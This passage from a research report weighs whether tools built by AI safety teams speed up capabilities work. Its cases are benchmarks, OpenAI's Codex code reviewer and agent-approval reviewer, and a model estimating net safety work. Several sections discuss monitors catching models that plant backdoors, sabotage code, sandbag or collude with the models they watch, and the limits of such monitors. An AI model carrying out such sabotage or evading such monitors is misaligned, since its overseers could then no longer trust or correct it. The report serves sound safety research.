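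The cleaner test did make it cheaper for capabilities researchers to check whether a change to a scaffold had improved it, because running impossible tasks costs money and yields no information. GPT-4o's scores allow a rough estimate of the saving. Suppose a change raises the score by a relative 15%, from 33.2% to 38.2% on Verified or from 16% to 18.4% on the original. In a run of 500 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 2.1 points on Verified and 1.6 on the original. The improvement is smaller relative to this chance variation on the original, so a team would need about 2.6 times as many tasks there to detect it with the same confidence.

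A well-funded company could have paid for the extra runs or cleaned the test itself. OpenAI collected about 5,100 reviews, and even if each had taken an hour and cost $100, they would have cost around half a million dollars in total. Not having OpenAI's cleaned version would therefore probably have delayed a leading company only briefly, and academics and small start-ups perhaps for longer.

RE-Bench had fewer substitutes, because measuring AI research was a newer idea and human comparisons are expensive. But Intology already had two other kinds of results to announce in November 2025, and four months later PostTrainBench gave it another way to compare agents with people. RE-Bench may have let Intology make its claim a few months early, but that doesn't mean it made Locus possible any sooner. RE-Bench also seems to have influenced large developers less than SWE-bench Verified did. Google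 put its SWE-bench score in the main results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and its RE-Bench score only in the safety results.

An effect on what people choose to work on is harder to rule out. A test of automated research makes the problem look important to ambitious engineers and gives them a clear way to show progress. A start-up that can say it beat human experts may find it easier to raise money and hire. If this happened at Intology, RE-Bench could have contributed to capabilities research even though nobody learned a new technique from it. There is no public evidence of how large this effect was.

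Capabilities researchers can also waste time on a popular test. In October 2026, shortly before Gemini 4's release, Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model* reported that the model did well on standard benchmarks but struggled with some coding tasks when employees used it. The sources were anonymous, and Google denied that the model was underperforming. If the sources were right, some of the work behind those scores did little to make the model more useful. Similarly, a company that worked for the last few points on SWE-bench Verified may have gained little besides better advertising.

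### The value of a shared measure

Despite these drawbacks, public tests let people outside a company check how capable its models are. Google could use RE-Bench without finding 61 experts of its own, METR could include it in a broader measure of progress, and a university lab could compare dozens of models in one table. Outsiders can also find mistakes in the tests. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the faults in the original SWE-bench, and it could do its own audits because it could read every task and test. Keeping some tasks private protects against leaks but makes this checking harder.

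Shared tests are most useful while models still fail them. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Opus 4.6 would presumably have saturated those tests even if nobody had treated them as targets. Leaks and deliberate score-chasing make this happen sooner, and a safety team then has to build a harder test or trust its colleagues' opinions.

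At an unconcerned company, the benefit also depends on whether anybody acts on the result. Google DeepMind has an alert level for RE-Bench and a policy for responding when a model reaches it. A company without such a policy might treat a high score only as good news, though its safety staff could still use the score to warn colleagues or outsiders. Running an existing public test would give the company little it could not already download. But a new internal test of research automation, with human scores, would give managers a new target.

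## OpenAI's automated code reviewer

Alignment researchers built OpenAI's code reviewer with a product team, and both groups wanted the whole company to use it. By contrast, developers used SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench for purposes that the safety teams behind them had not chosen.

The product was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Programmers and agents usually change shared code by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the main code. By 2025 agents could write these changes much faster than people could read them. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes AI-written code more likely to introduce severe bugs or security holes, by accident or on purpose. Trębacz, in a talk of the same name, described the subtler danger of a company producing so much code that its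 staff no longer understand it. Code review seemed a good place to add a safeguard because developers already used and trusted it.

### How the reviewer works

Most earlier AI reviewers worked from little more than the lines a change added or removed. Suppose a programmer alters a function so that it expects a time limit in milliseconds instead of seconds. The new lines may be correct, but another file still passes the function the number 30, meaning 30 seconds. OpenAI's reviewer can search the project's whole code repository for every place that uses the function. It can then write and run a short test to check whether any of them now times out after 30 milliseconds. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it also compares the stated purpose of a change with what the code does.

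Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the repository and run code. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further. Experienced engineers graded the comments but found it hard to judge code they didn't maintain. Trębacz sometimes thought a comment was wrong, then discovered after an hour's work that it was right.

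The reviewer could report every possible bug, but developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. The team therefore let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. It wanted comments that score highly on this measure:

value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking it − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has a 70% chance of being right and would save three hours of repairs if it is. Checking it takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another 15. The expected net saving is 126 − 10 − 4.5 minutes, or nearly two hours. A comment about a typo may be almost certainly right and still take more time than it saves. Developers can adjust this trade-off for their own project with written instructions.

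The same formula can justify a comment that is probably wrong. If there is a 2% chance that an agent has hidden a backdoor in the code, and the company would lose 10,000 minutes of work to a backdoor, the warning is worth about 175 minutes. But the warning's value depends on how much the company thinks it has to lose. A company might give almost no weight to sabotage by its own models, and would then tune the reviewer to ignore such suspicions.

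### Use inside and outside OpenAI

The researchers tried the reviewer in their own team, then extended it to the rest of OpenAI and to outside customers. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and by December it was reviewing every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories.

Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, though the people who react may not be typical. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, but gave no figure. These results suggest that developers found the reviewer useful, but they don't measure how many serious bugs it missed.

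The same underlying model writes and reviews code, so a model that had learned to write subtly bad code might also overlook it. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for human-written code. The researchers took this as a sign that the reviewer was still effective on AI-written code, but acknowledged that the two kinds of code may differ. In a separate test on known bugs, cutting the reviewer's computing budget hurt its performance more on AI-written code. Neither comparison measures how well the reviewer would catch deliberate sabotage.

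The reviewer has also helped capabilities research fairly directly. Trębacz and colleagues credit it with protecting high-value experiments and catching problems that would have blocked launches. TeamDay's *OpenAI Codex Code Review* (2025), a summary of an OpenAI video, mentions bugs in training runs that could have delayed important model releases. Catching such bugs helps safety experiments too, but OpenAI does far more training to make its models more capable.

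When a developer accepts or ignores a comment, OpenAI also gets some evidence about whether the criticism was right. Trębacz sees these responses as extra training data for recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people judge the outputs used to train other AI systems. Better judgements of code could also help train better coding agents. For now, the team treats the deployed reviewer and the checks used to train coding models as separate problems, because training checks can tolerate more false alarms.

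### A reviewer for agents' requests

In April 2026, an overlapping group described a second reviewer in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex normally works in a sandbox and has to ask a person before doing certain things outside it. The second reviewer is a separate agent that approves or refuses these requests instead. With it, sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

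One of the group's reasons was safety, since people who tire of constant requests may approve them without understanding them, or turn the restrictions off. The other was the "large productivity costs" when agents have to stop every few minutes. By the time of the announcement, this mode accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed and produced inside OpenAI. The group warned that the mode does not guarantee security and is not meant to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

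OpenAI recommended the code reviewer as an addition to human review, whereas the approval reviewer makes a decision that a person used to make. The change is safer if that person was approving everything without reading it, but if they were reading carefully, the company has given up a human check for speed.

### When checking limits the pace

Faster checking speeds up the whole process when agents are waiting for people. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) gives an example from OpenAI, where three engineers, later seven, spent five months building an internal product with Codex and wrote none of its code by hand. They merged about 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day, and estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

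As the agents produced more, the team found that "our bottleneck became human QA capacity" (quality assurance, which includes testing the product). The team let the agents operate the product and read its logs so they could reproduce bugs and test their own fixes. Agents also took over almost all code review, and human review became optional. The engineers had been spending every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written code until they automated much of that work too.

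A company's gain from a better code checker depends on what it did with unchecked code before. As an invented example, suppose agents write 100 changes a week and ten contain a serious bug. Without an automated reviewer, people have time to check 40 changes and catch 70% of the bugs in them. With one handling the routine problems, people can check 80 changes, and together they and the reviewer catch 80% of the bugs in those changes. The reviewer checks the other 20 alone and catches half the bugs.

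| Company's policy | Changes merged per week | Bugs that get through per week |
|---|---|---|
| Merge only what people have checked | 40 before, 80 after | 1.2 before, 1.6 after |
| Merge everything | 100 before, 100 after | 7.2 before, 2.6 after |

The careful company doubles its output. Each change is less likely to contain a bug, but more bugs get through in total because the company merges more changes. The careless company merges no more changes than before and lets through far fewer bugs, although it also saves time on repairs. An unconcerned company that already skips most checks might therefore gain more in reliability than in speed.

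It might also decide that it no longer needs people to check code. With the automated reviewer alone, five bugs would get through each week, still fewer than the original 7.2, and staff could spend all their review time on other work. The bug count would look like an improvement, but the staff would lose their understanding of the code.

### OpenAI's output figures

OpenAI's best-known productivity figure is that engineers who use Codex merge about 70% more pull requests. Romain Huet, its head of developer experience, gave the figure at an OpenAI event in 2025 and said the additional pull requests were real features rather than noise. Nicholson (2025), in *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, puts adoption among technical staff above 92%.

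This figure can't show how much the reviewer contributed. Codex also writes code, which could account for most or all of the increase. If Huet was comparing engineers who used Codex with those who didn't, the reviewer was checking both groups' code, so the comparison would miss much of its benefit. The few who didn't use Codex may also have had different jobs or worked more slowly to begin with.

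OpenAI's *Codex now generally available* could instead mean that the same engineers merged 70% more pull requests than before. That comparison has a different problem, because the coding agent could account for some of the increase. The share of engineers using Codex rose from just over half in July 2025 to nearly all by October, and the reviewer was introduced during that rise.

A study of another company shows that simple comparisons can be misleading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that wanted to double its output with AI. Early adopters were much more productive than their colleagues even before they used the tools, so the study compared each developer's output before and after adoption and accounted for changes that affected everyone. Output per developer had roughly doubled by the end, but the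 main estimate of the increase due to AI use was about 46%. This estimate combines the effects of writing and reviewing code with AI.

More recent OpenAI figures measure use instead of output. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as much text with Codex in June 2026 as in November 2025. Researchers were clearly relying on Codex more, but the figure doesn't measure how much faster their research went or how much of any speedup was due to the reviewer.

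### Evidence on speed and quality

Experiments at other companies come closer to isolating a reviewer's effect on speed. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long experiment at the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg, in which pull requests were divided into three groups and one group got an AI reviewer. The median review took about 25 minutes with the reviewer and 46 or 47 minutes in the two control groups. The average was 17% lower than in one control group and 29% lower than in the other. Both control groups were treated the same way, so the difference between them shows how much the average varied by chance. The experiment measured review time but not how many bugs got through.

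*RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026), from the software company Atlassian, also reported faster work. The company's automated reviewer cut the median time to complete a pull request by 30.8%, and people wrote 35.6% fewer comments. The reviewer may have found problems before people had to mention them, or people may have read the code less carefully.

But help with checking doesn't always save time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta in which review took about 5.5% longer when reviewers saw AI-suggested fixes, presumably because they had more to read. A second trial found no such delay when the software showed the fixes to code authors but collapsed them for reviewers.

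Evidence on quality is weaker. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that approves some changes without human review. Engineers reversed these changes a third as often as other changes. But the system selects changes that look unlikely to cause trouble, so engineers might have reversed them just as rarely with no review at all.

He and colleagues found that the share of changes engineers reversed stayed fairly flat while AI review grew from about 19% to 84% of pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment from about 39% to 21%. Quality did not suddenly collapse, but counting reversed changes would miss undiscovered security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain.

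A better experiment would randomly assign code changes to receive an automated review or not, then record how quickly people merged them and how many bugs appeared later. Researchers could also plant some sabotage, which may otherwise be too rare to measure. Trębacz and colleagues report no such experiment. Running one now would require OpenAI to turn the reviewer off for some changes, but the company could begin with low-risk projects.

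### Adoption and acceleration

OpenAI probably adopted the reviewer so widely because it is useful. Trębacz and colleagues write that "safety requires adoption", and they designed the reviewer to slow developers down as little as possible. This approach is attractive for a safety team with too little authority to impose measures that burden others. The team gets a monitor on every code change, and colleagues want to keep it because it catches their mistakes.

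The reviewer also lets the company build faster. OpenAI says the tool has been key to letting the Codex team "move fast with greater confidence". Managers may also use automated review as a reason to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review generally became less common as evidence of automation increased. Trębacz had already noticed people at OpenAI relying on the reviewer as proof that code was safe, although this did not yet seem to cause many missed bugs.

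Nobody took the reviewer from the team that built it, so this case is poor evidence that capabilities staff will take a tool that a safety team wants to keep to itself. It does show that a tool can spill over because the safety team succeeds in getting people to use it.

OpenAI might soon have built a similar reviewer without its alignment researchers. TATA 1mg was testing one in the summer of 2024, more than a year before OpenAI released its own, and a company that sells a coding agent has good reason to offer code review. If the reviewer would have arrived only slightly later without the researchers, their involvement did little to speed up capabilities research. Their most distinctive contribution may be testing whether a model can hide sabotage from a reviewer built on the same model, which a product team has less reason to do.

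## Ten safety staff at an unconcerned company: estimating the net effect

OpenAI's reviewer helped both safety and capabilities staff, but nobody has measured which group gained more. The same is true of the other documented tools, and there appears to be no published estimate for a small team at an unconcerned company. The model below, which is original to this report, illustrates how such a team could make one. It starts from Shlegeris's ten worried employees and estimates whether a research tool would raise or lower the total safety work that people finish before dangerous capabilities arrive.

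### The model

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Safety staff who use the tool | 10 | Shlegeris's scenario |
| u | Uplift: the fraction by which the tool raises their output | 0.5 | Guess |
| p | Probability that capabilities staff adopt the tool | 0.5 | Guess |
| g | Fraction by which adoption speeds up AI progress | 0.05 | Guess, with some evidence on its upper limit |
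| d | Delay before the company would have had an equivalent | 0.5 years | Guess, with some evidence from commercial agents |
| W | Other safety researchers, who lose time but don't get the tool | 100 | Guess |

Call the current rate of AI progress one unit a year. If the team builds nothing, the company makes d units of progress in d years, then gets its own tool and continues at 1 + g units a year. If capabilities staff adopt the team's tool at once, they make the same d units in d/(1 + g) years. From then on the company progresses at the same speed in both cases, so dangerous capabilities arrive sooner by

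time lost = d − d/(1 + g) = gd/(1 + g).

A tool that doubles the speed of progress (g = 1) six months early costs three months, as in the earlier example about OpenAI.

The model measures safety work in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is the work a safety researcher does in a year without the tool. If capabilities staff never adopt the tool, the team gains Su researcher-years per year for d years, or Sud in total. The gain stops after d years because the team would have had the company's tool by then anyway.

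If capabilities staff do adopt it, the team still gets its head start, but everyone loses gd/(1 + g) years at the end. By then the team is working at a rate of S(1 + u), so its own net gain falls from Sud to Sd(u − g)/(1 + g). The other researchers lose W × gd/(1 + g) and gain nothing. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

expected net safety work = d × { S[(1 − p)u + p(u − g)/(1 + g)] − pWg/(1 + g) }.

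The same formula is easier to read as a gain minus a cost:

expected net safety work = Sud − p × gd/(1 + g) × [S(1 + u) + W].

The gain depends only on the team, while the cost depends on everyone doing safety research. (If dangerous capabilities are less than d years away, the company never gets its own tool in time, and the time remaining takes the place of d.)

### The example

If capabilities staff ignore the tool, the team does an extra 2.5 researcher-years of work. If they adopt it, dangerous capabilities arrive about nine days sooner. The team still gains 2.1 researcher-years, but the other 100 safety researchers lose 2.4, so safety research as a whole loses about 0.2. With an even chance of adoption, the expected net gain is about 1.1 researcher-years.

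A team that counted only its own work would therefore build the tool even if capabilities staff were certain to adopt it. The ten people gain whenever u is larger than g, and they have no particular reason to notice that researchers at other organisations lose nine days.

The gain is also small enough that the time spent building the tool matters, and the formula leaves that time out. If four of the ten staff spend three months on it, they use up a researcher-year. A tool that two people can build in a week takes only two researcher-weeks.

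### Changing the inputs

In the next table, one input changes at a time and the others stay at their example values. The last column gives the value of the changed input at which the expected gain is zero.

| Input | Lower value | Net researcher-years | Higher value | Net researcher-years | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | −0.5 | 30 | +5.8 | about 5 |
| u | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1 | +3.6 | 0.27 |
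| p | 0.1 | +2.2 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.91 |
| g | 0.01 | +2.2 | 0.2 | −2.3 | 0.095 |
| d | 1 month | +0.2 | 2 years | +4.5 | none |
| W | 0 | +2.3 | 500 | −3.6 | 195 |

The delay has no break-even value because it multiplies both the gain and the loss. If the company would have had the tool next month anyway, building it now loses very little safety time, but the safety team also gains very little. Leike's argument that automation would happen anyway therefore affects the size of the net effect, but not whether it is positive or negative.

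The estimate changes if the company's tool would not do the safety team's work. Suppose capabilities staff would have had an equivalent tool in six months, but nobody would have built one suited to safety research for two years. The team's gain then lasts two years and rises to 10 researcher-years, while the expected harm stays at 1.4. If only safety researchers do a job, they can face a long wait for someone else to build a tool for it, and building it sooner can have almost no effect on anyone else.

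The number of outside researchers matters most when a careless company is in the lead. The earlier Glass.ai count was 373 safety staff at four large companies, nearly twice the break-even value of 195. If all of them except the team's own ten would each lose nine days of equally useful work, the example becomes a loss of about two researcher-years. Using W = 100 assumes that most of their work would not help at this company, or that many of them would go on working usefully after the company had built something dangerous.

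### How soon the company would have had a tool anyway

Commercial agents already do much of the work that a safety team might want to automate. By June 2026 Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's merged code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for research as well as coding, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, an AI system does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

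Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reported that Claude worked at that level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either took the lead or collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. A company with this infrastructure would gain little from an ordinary agent scaffold built by ten people.

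Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much worse at choosing goals. That gap may be closing. In an internal test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, Claude's success rate against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees (*Our latest work*). Better software might close part of that gap, so a safety team could still build something that a company can't simply buy.

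The delay probably also differs between companies. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered its most informative evidence, saying that the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, said that revealing what drives the speed-up risked "handing out a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also gave commercial reasons for the redactions. But if the safety reason is sound, other companies don't yet have everything that Anthropic has, and a safety team that built what one of them lacks could let that company have it much sooner.

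A reasonable guess for a leading company might be a few weeks for a general agent scaffold and several months for a well-tested pipeline that runs and scores experiments. The scaffold estimate is short because the company's own staff and suppliers are constantly improving their scaffolds. Six months is probably too long for the scaffold, since agents tend to work best without a prescribed workflow, but it could be too short for an unusual pipeline at a company that is behind.

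Good commercial agents also reduce the uplift, u. The team can use whatever the company already provides, so u should measure only what the team's own tool adds. If commercial agents cut u from 0.5 to 0.2, the net effect in the example is a loss.

### How much one tool could speed up AI progress

METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence for g. METR staff examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to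 the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

On these figures, all of Anthropic's AI use together has raised its rate of progress by about 80%. To produce a g of 0.05 (a 5% increase), one safety team's tool would have to contribute a sixteenth as much. That seems far too high for software that labels a model's internal features. It is more plausible for a research agent that most of the company uses every day, especially if the company had nothing like it before.

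The total is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The benchmarks also favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. But METR may have given too little weight to signs that growth has sped up further in recent months.

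Experts have underestimated how much AI speeds up progress before. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 15% to 30% this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ten employees with no special access to data would have trouble estimating more accurately.

#### From faster researchers to faster progress

Another way to estimate g is to start with the people who would use the tool. Greenblatt proposed a rough formula for this in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

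rate of research progress = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.

If researchers work four times as fast with the same compute, research progresses about 2.15 times as fast, because many of their experiments still have to wait for chips. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research and one-third to larger training runs. AI progress therefore speeds up by a factor of about 1.75:

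2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 (after rounding).

By the same formula, a g of 0.05 requires a tool that makes capabilities staff 14% faster at all their work. The example breaks even at 27%. If the tool made them 50% faster, the speedup the example assumes for safety staff, g would be about 0.17 and the expected result would be a loss of more than 1.5 researcher-years.

The positive result therefore depends on the tool helping safety staff much more than capabilities staff. That could happen if the tool were built around safety problems, or if capabilities staff already had good tools. Neither would be true of a general research agent at a company with poor tools, so the example's g is probably too low.

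Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for researcher speed. With these values, a tool that made capabilities staff 50% faster would produce a g of about 0.09 or 0.22, respectively. The net effect in the example remains slightly positive only at 0.09.

The company may also respond to faster researchers by buying more compute for them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this, and that counting the additional compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. That would be a reason to lower the 0.8 estimate for AI on its own. But if a safety team's tool prompts the company to buy chips, the resulting progress is an effect of building the tool and belongs in g. A 14% increase in both researchers' speed and experiment compute would raise g from 0.05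 to about 0.09, almost enough to cancel the expected gain.

#### More code and a few more releases

Estimates of g are badly wrong if they treat coding speed as the speed of AI progress. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI tools. It compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI.

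Together, the tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, but the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. The drop-off from lines of code to releases looks even steeper, since lines of code rose about 17-fold. Considered separately, agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. More new apps also appeared in online stores, but total use of new apps did not rise.

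Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review, combine and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so having much more of one makes up for very little of the other. In a simplified example where code and human effort count equally, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

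AI research has similar limits. Faster coding doesn't shorten a training run, and researchers still have to decide what to try. Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that when work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. If researchers spent half their time on that other work before the speedup, even instant coding could at most double their output.

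If AI coding tools together raised the output of capabilities staff by 30%, the same as the increase in releases, Greenblatt's formula would give a total g of about 0.10. A safety team's tool would then have to be half as useful as all the others combined to reach 0.05. That total is much lower than the 0.8 from METR's figures, partly because public GitHub projects are a poor stand-in for AI research. Anthropic's staff also use stronger models and far more agents than the average developer. The 180% increase in commits would give a misleading answer in either setting.

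Employees' self-reports can mislead in the same way. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If that were true of all their work, Greenblatt's formula would imply that AI progress was almost three times as fast, at the top of METR's range. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and the time one person saves can be lost waiting for a colleague or a training run.

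### The team's own uplift

The same caution applies to u. Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings of "productivity gain". One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another is how much faster everyone would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it. The first can be much larger, because people with a good tool take on quick tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The second is closer to what u should measure. A team that timed itself only on tasks its agent handled well would overestimate u and might build a tool that did more harm than good.

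Compute can also limit the gain. If Greenblatt's exponents apply to safety research, a tool that makes the ten people 50% faster raises their output by only 25% unless they get more chips. That is just below the break-even uplift of 27%. The real figure may be higher, because some safety work, such as designing tests or reading transcripts, needs less compute. But an estimate that allows for scarce compute in g should also allow for it in u.

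The available compute figures come from Anthropic, which takes safety seriously. In one week of July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the compute the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven work. The second figure suggests that Anthropic's safety researchers can get enough compute to benefit from automation. An unconcerned company would probably give its ten safety staff a smaller share, which the estimates discussed earlier put at 0.3% to 3%.

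There is even less evidence on p. OpenAI's reviewer spread through the company because its developers wanted it to, and there is no public record of capabilities staff adopting Anthropic's pipelines. Setting p at 50% is therefore a guess. For most tools, p and g will probably be high or low together, because the more a tool helps capabilities research, the more reason people have to adopt it. A team that has built something impressive should raise both estimates.

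### A company that is not in the lead

The example assumes that this company would be the first, or tied for first, to build dangerous capabilities. If a rival is a year ahead, speeding this company up by nine days won't change when those capabilities first appear. The outside researchers then lose no time before that point, and the expected gain rises from 1.1 to 2.3 researcher-years, the same result as setting W to zero.

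Competition could bring back part of the harm. The leader might speed up if a rival seemed to be catching up, or the lagging company might sell its improved models to researchers elsewhere. If a fifth of the lagging company's acceleration carried over to the leader, the outside researchers would count as 20 people instead of 100.

A lagging company can still cause a catastrophe. The ten employees need to know how much useful protection they can install before its systems become dangerous, whatever its rivals have done. Outside research helps only if they can use it at the company.

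Shlegeris expects many more concerned people outside such a company than inside it, and he wants them to help the ten. If a careless company is clearly in the lead, he suggests that more responsible companies might do safety research the leader can import. In the model, this outside help makes W large at the company whose speed-up would move the date for everyone. The ten should be most careful about spillover when their employer leads and people elsewhere are working on safeguards the ten could use.

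### Sharing the tool with outside researchers

If ten of the 100 outsiders also get the tool and gain the same uplift for the same six months, the total expected gain rises from 1.1 to 3.6 researcher-years. They add 2.5 researcher-years of work, while the harm from the lost time barely changes.

But a tool that leaves the company can also reach more capabilities staff. If sharing makes adoption certain, the gain falls to 2.1 researcher-years, which is still better than keeping the tool private in the original example. If capabilities staff at other companies adopt it too and g doubles to 0.1, there is a loss of 0.5. A release that reached far more than ten safety researchers could make up for this, but only if they used the tool, and the team couldn't tell from download counts who benefited.

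### When late safety work is worth more

The team gains extra work now but loses time at the end, just before dangerous capabilities arrive. The estimate gives both equal weight, but work in the last few weeks may be worth more. By then, researchers could test safeguards on models much like the dangerous ones and draw on better evidence about how those models fail. Better AI assistants may also let each person do more.

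In the example, the expected gain disappears if late work is worth about 1.8 times as much as early work. If better models had doubled every safety researcher's output by then, losing nine days would mean losing twice as much work, and the expected gain would become a loss of 0.2 researcher-years. Given how quickly research agents have improved in 2026, a doubling isn't an extreme assumption.

Early work has advantages too. A monitor finished now can catch mistakes for months, and the team can use what it learns from running it to improve the next version. Some safeguards also take a fixed amount of time to introduce, particularly at a company where ten people must persuade everyone else to accept them. If the tool lets the team start that process six months earlier, the extra hours of work could be much more useful than the same number of hours just before the danger arrives.

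The ten can partly choose which case they are in by choosing what to work on. If they use the tool to run more experiments on today's models, the results may be out of date by the time they need them. Using it to build and install monitoring early would make better use of the head start.

### Small effects across many teams

Forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive differ by years, so nobody could detect a nine-day change in that date. A team might reasonably conclude that its own tool doesn't matter. But if many teams reason this way at once, their tools can together cause a series of improvements, with no delays between them, that no team intended.

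Suppose ten teams of ten each build a different tool with the example's values, and adoption of each one speeds up progress at the same leading company. The combined expected gain would be only about 3.5 researcher-years, not counting the work of building the tools. Each tool considered alone has an expected gain of 1.1 researcher-years, which would add up to 11, but that figure leaves out the time each tool takes from the other nine teams. With all ten tools, dangerous capabilities would arrive about a month sooner on average, and all 100 team members and the 100 outsiders would lose that month.

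There may be fewer than ten different tools, since safety teams often need similar software. If several teams built nearly the same agent, capabilities staff would benefit from it only once, and without the first team they would have waited only until the second finished. Each team's delay would be shorter, but its own version would also be worth having for less time. The ten teams would also have duplicated work that one of them could have shared.

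The objection is strongest when each team leaves the others out of W. A team that includes them, along with the extra work their own tools let them do, will account for more of the harm. In the ten-team example, the other nine teams are equivalent to 135 researchers by the time dangerous capabilities arrive. Adding the 100 outsiders brings W to 235, above the break-even value of 195.

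## How a safety team can limit reuse

A safety team can choose what to build and, within limits, who gets a copy, but not how many capabilities researchers its company employs or how much compute they have. To limit reuse, it can build only safety-specific parts, keep its test data private, withhold code and findings, move the work to a separate organisation, or build nothing general.

### Building only the safety-specific parts

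The first option is to use the agents the company already provides and write only what nobody else there would, such as scorers for bad behaviour, collections of past failures and audit scenarios. In Anthropic's August pipeline, these were the parts a capabilities team would have had to replace.

Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* describes a procedure of this kind for trusted monitoring, in which a model that the team has reason to trust watches another model. Before the company finishes a new model, the team prepares tests of whether that model would collude with one it was supposed to watch. The team also prepares checks for serious misalignment, a way to detect sandbagging (doing badly on a test on purpose), and procedures for tasks such as automated attacks on the company's safeguards. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests and then has the model carry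 out the procedures while a monitor watches it. The team benefits from each new model without building an agent.

The drawback is that the team can only work as fast as the company's agents allow, which could be a serious problem at a company with poor ones. But working this way can still be worthwhile even if it slows the team a lot. If it halves the uplift in the ten-person example, from 0.5 to 0.25, and cuts the effect on AI progress to a tenth, the expected gain is still about 1.1 researcher-years.

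Some safety-specific software is easier to convert to capabilities work than it looks. Hobbhahn notes that a pipeline that writes evaluations could, with slight changes, also write training environments. He had alignment training in mind, but a capabilities team could use the same pipeline to write coding tasks. Scenarios about deception would be much less useful to that team than the software that wrote them.

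### Keeping test data private

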